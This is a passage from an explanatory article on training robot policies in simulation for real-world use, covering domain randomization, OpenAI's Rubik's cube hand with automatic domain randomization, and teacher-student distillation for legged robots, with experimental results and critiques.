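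Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a version for any loss function, assuming that the network can compute separate features for $x$ and $e$ before combining them. The network's average loss is lowest at some value of $e$. A network that treated every image as if it had that value would ignore $e$ and do at least as well overall. So one of the best possible networks ignores the irrelevant factors, though the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

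The argument fails if $e$ carries information about the label. This can happen in contrastive learning, a way of training without human labels. The network is given one frame of a video and must pick a later frame of the same video from a set of candidates. If every simulated video has its own random table texture, the network can find the right frame by matching textures, so randomizing the texture encourages the network to encode it. Rabinovitz and colleagues fix this by rendering the later frame with a different texture.

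It also fails if the network can't separate the two kinds of factor, perhaps because the network is too small or a distractor hides part of the cube. The network can then at best compromise between the possibilities. The formula also averages over the whole distribution, whereas real training uses a finite sample. If that sample has few enough textures, a network can memorize what to do for each one.

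### The first experiments

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a network to fly a small quadrotor drone along corridors using one ordinary camera. They modelled 12 hallways in simulation, used nine for training, and randomized the wall textures, lights, furniture and camera height. The network divides each image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and estimates how well the drone would stay clear of obstacles if it flew towards each cell. To produce the training targets, the simulator placed the drone at a random spot and tried all 1,681 directions from there, which would be impractical with a real drone.

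In a three-metre-wide corridor at Berkeley, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions. A version that had only learned to recognize free space within one metre collided 13 times over nearly the same distance. In a narrower building with glossy walls, the full method had four collisions in 55 metres and the simpler one had seven in 53. During another flight, the drone flew through an opening in a wall and then crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. The simulated training hallways had contained nothing like that door.

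Reaching a cube-sized target takes more precision than avoiding walls. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to estimate an object's coordinates from a webcam image. The simulator covered every surface with a random flat colour, gradient or chequer pattern, added up to ten distractor objects, and moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimetre box. The target's colour changed too, so the network could recognize it only by its size and shape.

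The detectors' typical error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A Fetch robot then used two of the detectors to pick up objects in cluttered scenes and succeeded in 38 of 40 trials. The detectors only located the objects, and standard motion-planning software chose the movements, so the trials didn't yet test a policy that acts directly on images.

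Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, which fits the worry about memorization. Training without distractors raised the average error in scenes with distractors from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Image noise made almost no difference. Fixing the simulated camera in place raised the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, which they describe as a slight effect.

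James, Davison and Johns (2017), in *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, trained a single network to make an arm find a cube, grasp it, carry it to a basket and drop it in. The simulator planned the movements from the objects' known positions, and the network learned to reproduce the resulting motor velocities from images and joint angles. After training on a million images from about 4,000 episodes, the network completed all 32 trials on the real arm. Reaching a given success rate on the real arm took up to four times as many training images as in simulation.

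Their comparisons show which variations this task needed. Each row below comes from 32 real trials.

| Change to the training images | Reached the cube | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain colours instead of complex textures | 100% | 69% | 44% |
| No shadows | 81% | 46% | 19% |
| Camera always in the same place | 100% | 9% | 3% |
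| No randomization, colours close to the real ones | 72% | 0% | 0% |

James and colleagues found that a fixed camera caused almost total failure, while Tobin and colleagues found it a minor problem. The results are compatible because James and colleagues counted the cube as reached when the gripper came within about two centimetres of it. An extra error of 0.7 centimetres, as in Tobin's experiment, would often still count as a reach but spoil the grasp.

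A network without memory always reached the cube but never finished the task, probably because a single image often doesn't show whether the gripper has closed.

The perfect score applies to a tidy scene with the expected cube. Success fell to 75% with distractors on the table, 56% under a moving spotlight, and 41% with a cube half the size. The simulator had also varied the cube's colour around an estimate of the real one, so James and colleagues' network, unlike Tobin and colleagues', could use colour to find the cube.

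### Which variations matter for a large modern policy?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It combines a language model of seven billion parameters with two pretrained image encoders. For each of five tasks with a two-armed robot, they fine-tuned the model on 100 simulated demonstrations and tested it on the real robot without further training.

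The main experiment varied five things in the simulator, one at a time and in combination. Tests on the real robot used different tablecloths, lighting, objects or numbers of distractors, and different object positions. Each policy was tested in 260 real trials per task, or 520 for placing a cup on a coaster. The table gives the average of the five tasks' success rates.

| Varied in simulation | Average real success |
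|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractors | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position (by up to 1 cm) | 21% |
| Table height (by up to 3 cm either way) | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Changing the geometry by a few centimetres helped more than changing the scenery. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between the policy's visual input and its movements, and their counts support this. Even with a white background, normal lighting, familiar objects and no distractors, the policy trained without variation succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials. Varying the textures raised this to 28, and varying the table height raised it to 50. These trials contained little unfamiliar scenery, so much of the failure must have had another cause, most likely small errors in height and viewpoint. James and colleagues' arm, trained with a fixed camera,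 had failed in much the same way.

The ranking may not hold for other systems. Changes in texture and a three-centimetre change in table height can't be measured on a common scale, so the comparison depends on the ranges that Jin and colleagues chose. The image encoders' earlier training may also have made them tolerant of new textures and lighting, so appearance randomization would have less to add. By contrast, James and colleagues trained their network only on simulated images, and it succeeded less than half as often when plain colours replaced complex textures.

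Randomizing appearance still helped when combined with other variation. On all five tasks, adding textures to variation in height and camera position worked better than adding distractors. Even the policy trained on every kind of variation did worst in real scenes with distractors, succeeding in 25% of them, compared with 45% of scenes with changed lighting. Success also varied by task, from 63% for stacking two bowls to about 12% for hitting a block with a hammer.

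Jin and colleagues also compared drawing new values once per episode with drawing them at every frame. Drawing them at every frame raised the average real-world success rate from 15% to 21% for textures and from 21% to 27% for camera position, but only from 13% to 14% for lighting. Muratore and colleagues objected to redrawing a cube's size at every step, but their objection doesn't apply to wallpaper, which doesn't affect how anything moves. Jin and colleagues kept table height and distractors constant within each episode because changing them would have disrupted the demonstrated movement.

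They attribute the gain to the policy paying more attention to the objects that matter. Part of it may simply come from seeing more varied backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations and one random draw per episode, the policy sees at most 100 combinations of backgrounds for each task. A demonstration of ringing a bell lasts 85 steps on average, so drawing at every frame gives about 8,500. Tobin and colleagues needed at least 1,000 textures for good accuracy, although with a very different network.

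The training method also made a large difference. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a slightly modified model on the demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding it only for completing the task. Average real-world success rose from 6% to 33% without any scene variation in the simulator, and to 43% with it. Much of the improvement probably came from the policy constantly encountering the results of its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, which rarely happens when a policy only copies demonstrations.

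### Making the simulator look real

An engineer can also try to make the simulated images match real ones instead of varying them. Sadeghi and Levine compared the two approaches by testing how well networks marked the free space in 620 real corridor images, with a depth camera supplying the correct answers. A network trained on a textured 3D scan of a hallway in one of the two test buildings did worse than one trained on nine invented hallways with random textures and lighting. They concluded that less realistic but more diverse images can be the better choice.

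But the scan covered a single hallway, so it had less variety as well as more realism. Jin and colleagues kept the variety constant and changed only the quality of the rendering. With all five factors randomized, average real-world success was 15% with a basic renderer, 30% with coarse ray tracing (computing an image by following paths of light), and 38% with finer ray tracing. They call the last improvement marginal, which fits the bell task, where success rose from 46% to 50%, but hardly fits the cup task, where it rose from 23% to 41%. Realism clearly helped in this study, though Mozifian and colleagues may well be right that variation can help without being realistic.

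Errors in the simulated physics reduced success less. When Jin and colleagues cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared, lowered the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.001, and made objects bouncier, average success fell only from 38% to 30%. But these policies learned by copying demonstrations, so bad physics could affect them only by distorting those demonstrations. A policy that learned by trial and error in such a simulator could exploit the errors directly.

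Better rendering takes more computing time, and a scan covers only the place scanned. Newer reconstruction methods such as Gaussian splatting build a scene by fitting many small, blurred patches of colour to photographs. Someone still has to photograph each place, and a robot can't pick up a reconstructed cup until someone has separated it from the table and given it a mass and a solid shape.

### Translating the image

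A separate network can translate between simulated and real images, either by making simulated images look like photographs before the policy trains on them or by making the camera's images look simulated while the robot is running. Training this network normally requires real images, so Jin and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison. Tobin and colleagues had earlier objected that some of these methods also need real-world labels or rewards, which are harder to collect than images.

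Randomized-to-canonical adaptation networks (RCAN) learn the translation without real images. The simulator renders each scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard style, and the network learns to turn the random version into the standard one. On the robot, the network translates camera images into the same standard style, so the policy only has to handle that style. The drawback is that the translator must run at every step, and if it shifts or erases a small object, the policy acts on an incorrect image.

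### Replacing pixels with points

A policy can also take 3D points as input instead of pixels. *Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) represents each relevant object as 128 points and adds more for the gripper. On the real robot, one vision-language model reads the instruction and names the relevant objects, another finds them in the image, and a third network traces their outlines. A stereo camera and a depth-estimation network supply the distance to each point. In simulation, the points come directly from the objects' known shapes. Haldar and colleagues keep only the points that the real camera could see, and add about one centimetre of noise.

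The training set had 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks with bowls, mugs and plates. Without any real robot data, the policies succeeded in 68 of 90 real trials, while policies trained on the simulated images failed completely. A single policy for all three tasks succeeded in 72 of 90 trials, and adding 45 real demonstrations per task raised its score to 90 of 90.

Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding the rest of the scene. A policy that received points from everything in the work area succeeded in 27 of 90 trials, and in none when the background contained distractors. Point Bridge did about as well with those distractors as without them. Its policy doesn't have to learn which parts of an image to ignore, because large vision models filter them out first. Those models learned from enormous numbers of real images, so the method avoids real data only in the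 robot's own training.

It also depends on accurate depth and a known viewpoint. Success fell to 40 of 90 trials with an ordinary depth camera, which handles shiny objects badly, and to 42 of 90 when the simulated demonstrations came from eight different viewpoints instead of the real camera's own. The extra processing limits the robot to five decisions per second, compared with 15 for the image-based policies, which could be too slow for fast-moving tasks. Haldar and colleagues add that the points omit context a robot may need in a cluttered space, such as an obstacle not mentioned in the instruction.

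## How did OpenAI's robot hand learn to handle a Rubik's cube?

Turning an object in a robot hand is harder to simulate than pushing a puck, because several soft fingertips keep making and breaking contact with it. In 2018, OpenAI's Dactyl system turned a block in a five-fingered hand, using both randomized physics and randomized images. The team included Andrychowicz from the puck experiment and Tobin from the work on locating objects.

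### The 2018 block-turning system

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 joints and 20 pairs of tendons. The program sets a target orientation for a block lying on the palm, and the hand has to turn the block to within about 23 degrees of it. The program then sets another target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets in a row.

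The researchers calibrated their simulation against the real hand, but it remained crude. It applied forces directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The policy didn't use the hand's touch sensors because they respond to air pressure and temperature as well as to force, which is difficult to simulate. Instead, a motion-capture system with 16 cameras tracked the fingertips. Either the same system or a neural network fed by three ordinary cameras located the block.

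For each episode, the program multiplied masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, the block's dimensions by 0.95 to 1.05, and the joints' damping by 0.3 to 3. It also added effects the physics engine left out, such as delayed commands, play in the motors, small random pushes on the block, and tracking markers that briefly froze. The engineers set all these ranges by hand.

The policy is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. About 12 times a second, it picks a change in angle for each joint it controls. The reward is the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for dropping the block. During training, a second network estimated future rewards from privileged information, meaning data that is available in the simulator but that the real robot can't reliably sense, such as the exact speed of every joint.

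Randomization made training much slower. The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the level it reached in about three years without randomization. On a large cluster, this increased the training time from about 1.5 hours to 50.

The table shows how many targets in a row the real hand reached, over 10 trials per policy.

| Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization, policy with memory | 18.8 | 13 |
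| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added effects (delays, play in the motors and so on) | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |
| All randomization, no memory | 4.6 | 3 |

The researchers alternated the trials of the first five policies on the same robot, so gradual wear can't explain the differences between them. Leaving out the delays and other added effects hurt performance as much as leaving out the randomized masses and friction. Removing sensor noise from training made little difference when motion capture, which is very precise, tracked the block. When the camera network located the block instead, removing the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

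The reality gap remained large. The best-known policy in the table averaged 43.4 targets in simulation, more than twice its score on the real hand. The real hand averaged 7.8 targets with an octagonal prism instead of a block, and managed only a few turns with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the ball was difficult because they hadn't randomized the parameters that govern rolling.

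The memory comparison fits the theory of implicit identification. In a simulator without randomization, networks with and without memory learned equally fast and well. The memoryless network fell behind only when the physics varied. However, the researchers tested those policies on the real hand at different times, and the hand often broke and sometimes behaved differently after repairs.

### Automatic domain randomization

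Setting the randomization ranges had taken months of adjusting the simulator, training a policy and testing it on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this manual work with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens a range whenever the policy performs well at the edge of that range.

1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with every physical parameter at its calibrated value.
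2. About half the time, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the lower or upper edge of its current range. It draws all the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. The policy runs in that world, and the program records how many targets it reaches.
4. After 240 results for the same edge, the program averages them. If the average is at least 20 targets, the edge moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the edge moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise it stays where it is.

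In the remaining episodes, the program draws every parameter at random from its current range. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.

For example, ADR adjusts the block's size through a parameter $\lambda$, which gives a block of $5.5 \times e^{0.15\lambda}$ centimetres. Suppose $\lambda$ currently ranges from −0.50 to 0.50, so blocks measure between 5.10 and 5.93 centimetres. To update the upper limit, ADR fixes $\lambda$ at 0.50 in 240 episodes and finds that the policy reaches 23 targets on average. It therefore raises the limit to 0.52, and the largest block grows to 5.95 centimetres. ADR would have left the limit unchanged if the average had been 14, and lowered it to 0.48 if the average had been 8.

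Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of variation by the ADR entropy. With $d$ parameters, each drawn uniformly between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, it is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

This is the average logarithm of the ranges' widths, so $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is a typical width (the geometric mean). If there were only two parameters, with widths of 1 and 4, the entropy would be $(0 + 1.386)/2 = 0.693$, which corresponds to a typical width of 2. Widening the first range from 1.00 to 1.02, as in the block example, would raise the entropy to 0.703. A negative entropy means that the typical width is below 1.

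An edge can move outward even if the policy fails in some of the simulated worlds at that edge, because the program checks only average performance. It also tests one edge at a time. The policy may handle the largest block and the slipperiest fingers separately but fail when they occur together, a combination that random draws rarely produce.

ADR can vary only what the simulator models. To cover other effects, Akkaya and colleagues added a neural network that disturbed the hand's commands and pushed on the object. They gave the network new random weights at the start of each episode. The disturbances depended on the current positions of the hand and object, and ADR controlled their strength. The researchers also tried training an adversary to make the policy fail, but policies trained with the random networks transferred better to a separate set of simulated worlds, which they attribute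 to the greater variety of the disturbances.

### How much did wider ranges help?

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block. The table gives the mean number of targets reached in 10 real trials, with a 95% confidence interval. The simulated scores come from the hand-set worlds, which no ADR policy had trained in.

| Policy | ADR entropy | Simulation | Real hand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
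| 2018 policy, original trials | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 6.6–31.0 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 0.2–7.8 |
| Hand-set ranges, 13.8 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 0.3–5.1 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0–3.4 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 0.5–5.9 |
| ADR, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 5.2–21.4 |
| ADR, longer run (XL) | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 7.0–25.0 |
| ADR, longest run (XXL) | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 17.6–46.4 |

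The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for about 13.8 days, which had the same network, computing power and training settings. The policy with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, but on the real hand it averaged 2.7 targets, compared with 13.3 for the ADR policy. A gap that large is unlikely to come from chance variation between trials, but each policy was trained only once, so the intervals don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

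The 2018 policy's drop from 18.8 to 4.0 may be the most practical result in the table. The network hadn't changed, but the researchers had since modified the fingertips, the tendons and the rest of the set-up. The randomization ranges had been tuned by hand for the earlier version of the robot and apparently didn't cover the new one.

The XXL policy did best and clearly beat the 2018 policy on the same set-up. Its typical range was at least twice as wide as the hand-set ranges. Akkaya and colleagues also write that the policy significantly beat the original 2018 result, but the intervals of 17.6–46.4 and 6.6–31.0 overlap too much to rule out chance. The XL and XXL runs used more computing power, so the improvement from 13.3 to 32.0 reflects longer training as well as wider ranges.

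Gradually widening the ranges helped. The researchers took the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each set. In simulation, all of these learned more slowly than a policy trained with ADR, and those with the widest ranges were the slowest. This fits Jakobi's warning about too much variation, a problem ADR reduces by adding variation only when the policy can handle it.

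The simulator's accuracy still mattered, even with wide randomization ranges. In the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends before the one nearer the fingertip, while the 2018 simulator bent both by about the same amount. The researchers corrected this and recalibrated the joints, then compared policies trained in the old and new simulators on a simplified cube with only two movable faces. The mean number of face turns on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

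### Locating the cube with cameras

A Rubik's cube has six faces that turn, so the robot needs each face's angle as well as the cube's position and orientation. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate these from simulated images from three cameras, with random lighting, materials, backgrounds and camera positions. They measured the network's errors with and without that variation.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulation | Orientation error, real | Position error, real |
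|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.4 mm |
| Randomization | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.5 mm |

Without randomization, the network was more accurate in simulation but did no better on real images than random guessing, which gives an average orientation error of about 126.5 degrees. Setting the image ranges with ADR instead of by hand reduced the orientation error on real images only slightly, to 7.48 degrees, which suggests that varying the images mattered far more than how the ranges were chosen.

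Reading the face angles was harder because the coloured centre of a standard cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single image can't show how far the face has turned. For the "vision-only" tests, the team cut a corner out of each centre sticker. Most other tests used cameras to locate the cube and read the face angles from a modified Giiker cube, a commercial cube with built-in sensors and Bluetooth. In both set-ups, motion capture tracked the fingertips, so even the "vision-only" tests relied on laboratory equipment.

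### The Rubik's cube results

The policy alternated between flips, which bring a new face to the top, and rotations, which turn the top face by 90 degrees. The researchers modelled the cube as 26 rigid pieces with rounded edges, so that slightly misaligned faces wouldn't jam. They made only a rough attempt to match a real cube's friction and other dynamics.

For the main test, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips. Scrambling is as difficult for the hand as solving because it requires the same kinds of movements, and starting with a solved cube made each trial easier to set up. A complete scramble needed 43 successful movements, and 22 counted as half. The table gives the results of 10 real-world trials per policy, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

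| Policy | Face angles from | Mean movements | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% (0–31) | 0% (0–31) |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% (0–31) | 0% (0–31) |
| ADR, months (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% (7–65) | 10% (0–45) |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% (26–88) | 20% (3–56) |
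| Same XXL policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% (3–56) | 0% (0–31) |

With equal training, ADR's advantage was much less impressive for the cube than for the block. After two weeks, the policy trained with ADR averaged 3.8 movements and the one trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8. That difference could be due to chance, and neither policy got halfway. The good results came only after months of training on a larger scale. No one trained a policy with hand-set ranges for that long, so the cube experiment doesn't show how much of the final success was due to ADR.

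The best policy rarely failed at a single movement, but it usually failed before completing a full solution. With the sensor-equipped cube, it completed 268 movements and failed eight times, a failure rate of about 3%. If every movement were equally likely to fail, the chance of completing the 43 in a row needed for a full scramble would be about 28%, which is consistent with two successes in 10 attempts. To solve 90% of full scrambles, the policy could fail only about one movement in 400.

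Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still complete several movements in each case. They didn't measure how often it failed, so these demonstrations are suggestive but can't be compared with the other results.

The team trained the cube policy on 64 graphics processors and 29,440 processor cores for several months, and it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is roughly 130 times what the 2018 block policy needed. During those months, the team kept changing the simulator, ADR and the network. To avoid starting again after each change to the network, they trained the new network to imitate the old one. Training the final design from scratch might take less experience, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

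### Does the hand learn during a trial?

Akkaya and colleagues call implicit identification "emergent meta-learning". During a trial, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. The researchers looked for evidence of meta-learning in simulation, both by interfering with the policy and by examining its memory.

In the interference tests, they ran 10,000 trials in which the policy had to complete 50 flips. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones about 4. This doesn't prove much by itself, because the cube starts in a random and possibly awkward position. So the researchers made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th:

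- Erasing the policy's memory slowed the next flip, and the policy then sped up again. It rarely failed.
- Drawing new physical parameters also slowed it temporarily, and caused more failures than erasing the memory.
- Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, followed by a gradual decline. The policy never quite caught up with one that had a disabled joint from the start.

The memory test is weaker evidence than it looks. The policy doesn't receive joint angles or speeds, so it needs memory just to track how the fingers and cube are moving. Erasing the memory destroys that information along with anything the policy has learned about the physics. The other two tests leave the memory intact, and the slow recovery from a disabled joint is hard to explain unless the policy adjusts to the damage.

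The researchers then trained a small separate network to predict physical parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but within about five seconds they were more than 80% accurate. Its accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for the movements. The memory therefore contains information about the cube's size, but this test alone can't show that the policy uses it.

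Policies trained with wider ranges stored more of this information. The small network's accuracy rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for the XL policy. However, the first three of the four policies were snapshots from a single training run, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the policy adapts to its environment in simulation. The evidence that it adapts on the real hand is weaker, and consists mainly of the 2018 comparison between policies with and without memory and informal observations, such as the hand's tendency to drop the cube early in a trial. None of the tests involved learning a new task, which many people would expect from the word "meta-learning".

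### Did the hand solve the cube?

The paper's title drew public criticism. Critics objected that a conventional algorithm had chosen the moves, that some runs used a cube with sensors inside, and that the hand often dropped the cube.

Akkaya and colleagues report that an existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves. They say openly that the problem they studied was sensing and control, and software had long been able to find the moves easily. But "solving" a Rubik's cube usually means working out the moves, so a reader who saw only the paper's title could easily misunderstand what the neural network had learned.

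The objection about the sensors is more relevant to the result, because every full scramble in the 10-trial tests used the sensor-equipped cube. OpenAI described that cube as a stepping stone while the camera system was unfinished, and as a way to test the policy without added camera errors. With cameras alone, half the trials ended after three or four movements.

In eight of its 10 trials, the best policy dropped the cube or ran out of time before completing the full scramble. Akkaya and colleagues reply that no cube requires more than 26 quarter turns, and almost all need fewer. They also note that earlier cube-solving machines could do nothing else, whereas theirs was a general-purpose hand. This is a fair defence of the choice of task, although each of OpenAI's policies also performed only one task.

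### Robot hands since 2019

The next advance was *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator that runs on graphics processors. It reproduced the block task in simulation with OpenAI's inputs and randomization, using networks with and without memory. In 2022, DeXtreme transferred block-turning from simulation to a real Allegro hand, which has 16 joints and is simpler than OpenAI's.

Researchers still make training harder as the policy improves, though not always by varying the physics. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, trained a 22-joint hand to move an object to a given position and orientation. The first targets required changes of up to 5 degrees and 10 millimetres. Whenever the policy succeeded in 40% of attempts near the current limit, the program raised the limit, up to a maximum of 180 degrees and 30 millimetres. In simulation, raising the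 limit gradually increased success over the full range of targets from 6.2% to 59.5%.

Lin and colleagues set the physics ranges by hand, for example varying friction from half to double its normal value. Their policy has no recurrent memory and receives only the last three observations, which cover about a tenth of a second. That is little time to identify an object's physical properties, so the policy probably relies more on robustness than OpenAI's did. With the same randomization, the real hand reached three targets in a row in 80% of attempts when training included a reward for keeping a secure grip, and in 20% when it did not.

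ADR is also still in use. *DexFormer* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a version that adjusts an overall difficulty level from 0 to 10 while training a policy to grasp objects with several different hands. The policy infers which hand it is controlling from recent observations, much as OpenAI's policy appeared to infer the size of the cube.

In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a person's hand movements supply the targets, and a policy trained in simulation determines how the robot's fingers should move the object. On a real 22-joint hand, the system completed 79 of 105 trials, including tasks with a hammer, screwdriver and light bulb. Copying the person's finger positions directly succeeded in only six. Training used four graphics cards running about 62,000 simulated environments at once, far less hardware than OpenAI's cube policy needed.

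During training, the program randomly chose some joints and briefly held their commands at the previous value. This masking taught the policy to cope with joints that responded late or not at all, a problem that had also mattered for the puck-pushing arm. Without masking, performance fell substantially in all three tasks tested on the real robot, and in at least one the policy never succeeded. Li and colleagues call masking critical for transfer, but those tests didn't remove the other kinds of randomization, so they can't show that masking mattered most.

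The same team ran a test similar to OpenAI's with a cheaper four-fingered hand, giving it new targets until it failed. It averaged 41 targets in a row with a cylinder and 12 with a box. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 32 from OpenAI's best block policy, because this test required the object to match the target's position as well as its orientation. The system needs motion capture and a separately trained policy for each object.

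Some recent robot hands use touch, which OpenAI had avoided. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) reduced the readings from an array of touch sensors to a single force and its location, which a simulator can also calculate. They measured the sensors' delay, matched the simulated motors to the real ones, and randomized the remaining differences. An Allegro hand then inserted pegs into holes and balanced a ball without cameras.

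With joint readings alone, the hand inserted the peg in 26 of 60 trials. Adding a signal for whether each group of sensors was touching something raised this to 32, and using force and location worked better still. The policy's memory also appeared to contain information about an object's mass, as the memory of OpenAI's policy did to a limited extent. But Pan and colleagues left out sideways forces, which help show whether an object is slipping, because their simulator estimated them unreliably.

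## How do walking robots adapt to ground they never trained on?

OpenAI's hand policy seemed to estimate a cube's size within about five seconds of handling it. A walking robot has to react faster, because one bad step can knock it over. The right step depends on how slippery the ground is, how much weight the robot is carrying and whether there is a ledge in front of its shin. A robot without cameras can't sense any of these directly. It has only proprioception, meaning measurements of its own body, mainly the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of its torso.

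A robot's proprioception gives clues about the terrain. When a leg pushes backwards, the foot slides further on ice than on gravel, and a leg that stops halfway through its swing has probably hit something. In principle, a policy with memory can learn to use these clues from reward alone, but OpenAI needed an enormous amount of computing to do this. Legged-robot researchers found a method that needs less computing, called teacher-student distillation. They train one policy that receives facts about the terrain that the robot can't sense directly, then train another to imitate it without them.

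### Learning from a teacher with perfect information

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used this method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 44 kilograms, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*.

1. The teacher learns to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Besides the ordinary readings $o_t$, it receives privileged information $e_t$. This consists of 71 numbers, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction under each foot, and any outside force on the body. Part of the network compresses $e_t$ into a vector $\bar l_t$ of 64 numbers. The rest turns $\bar l_t$ and $o_t$ into an action $\bar a_t$, which adjusts the timing and position of each foot.
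2. The student receives $o_t$ and a history $H_t$ of the last 100 readings, which covers two seconds. It computes its own vector $l_t$ from the history, and then an action $a_t$.
3. The student walks around the simulator. At every step, the program also works out what the teacher would have done in the same situation, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

The difference is measured by the imitation loss

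$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar a_t(o_t, e_t) - a_t(o_t, H_t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l_t(e_t) - l_t(H_t)\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the student's action with the teacher's. The second compares the two vectors, which trains the student to infer from its history what the teacher's network extracted from the true terrain. A student trained without the second term climbed fewer steps.

The student does the walking in step 3 because recordings of the teacher's walks would contain few examples of a trapped foot. The teacher receives the height of every ledge and lifts its feet in time. The blind student often hits ledges, and if it had learned only from the teacher's walks, it would have had little guidance on what to do next. When the student gathers the data, it gets its foot caught, and the teacher's action shows how to free it. This procedure is called dataset aggregation, or DAgger.

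The simulated terrain consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs. As in OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, the terrain got harder as the policy improved. The program selected mainly terrain that the policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. Training the teacher took about 12 hours on a desktop computer, and training the student took another four.

Lee and colleagues also tried to train a student-type network with 0.4 seconds of history directly by reinforcement learning. It never learned to walk up a slope or climb a step, although the same network succeeded with a teacher. Longer histories made little difference on smooth slopes but helped a great deal on steps, especially with the hind legs. When the simulator pushed the robot sideways with 50 newtons, it drifted 35.5% less using a policy with two seconds of history than using one with a single reading.

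The real robot walked through mud, snow, undergrowth and running water, none of which the simulator contained. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud. With an earlier hand-engineered controller, it averaged about 0.2 on both, counting only the stretches where it stayed upright. In the Urban Circuit of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces, two robots using the learned controller completed four one-hour missions without a failure. With a 10-kilogram load that training had never included, the robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres.

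The student trained on rigid ground, but it may have handled vegetation and cargo as pushes like those the simulator had applied during training. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged information from the student's internal signals. When the robot carried a load, the reconstruction showed a force pressing down on it. In thick vegetation, it showed a force opposing the robot's motion. If this explanation is right, the training distribution's support is wider than a list of terrains suggests, and a simulator can prepare a robot for bushes without containing any, as long as it includes forces that produce the same signals at the joints.

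### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Lee and colleagues' student learned to interpret its history and to act on it at the same time. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, split these jobs between two networks. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, first trains an encoder $\mu$ and a base policy $\pi$ together by reinforcement learning:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

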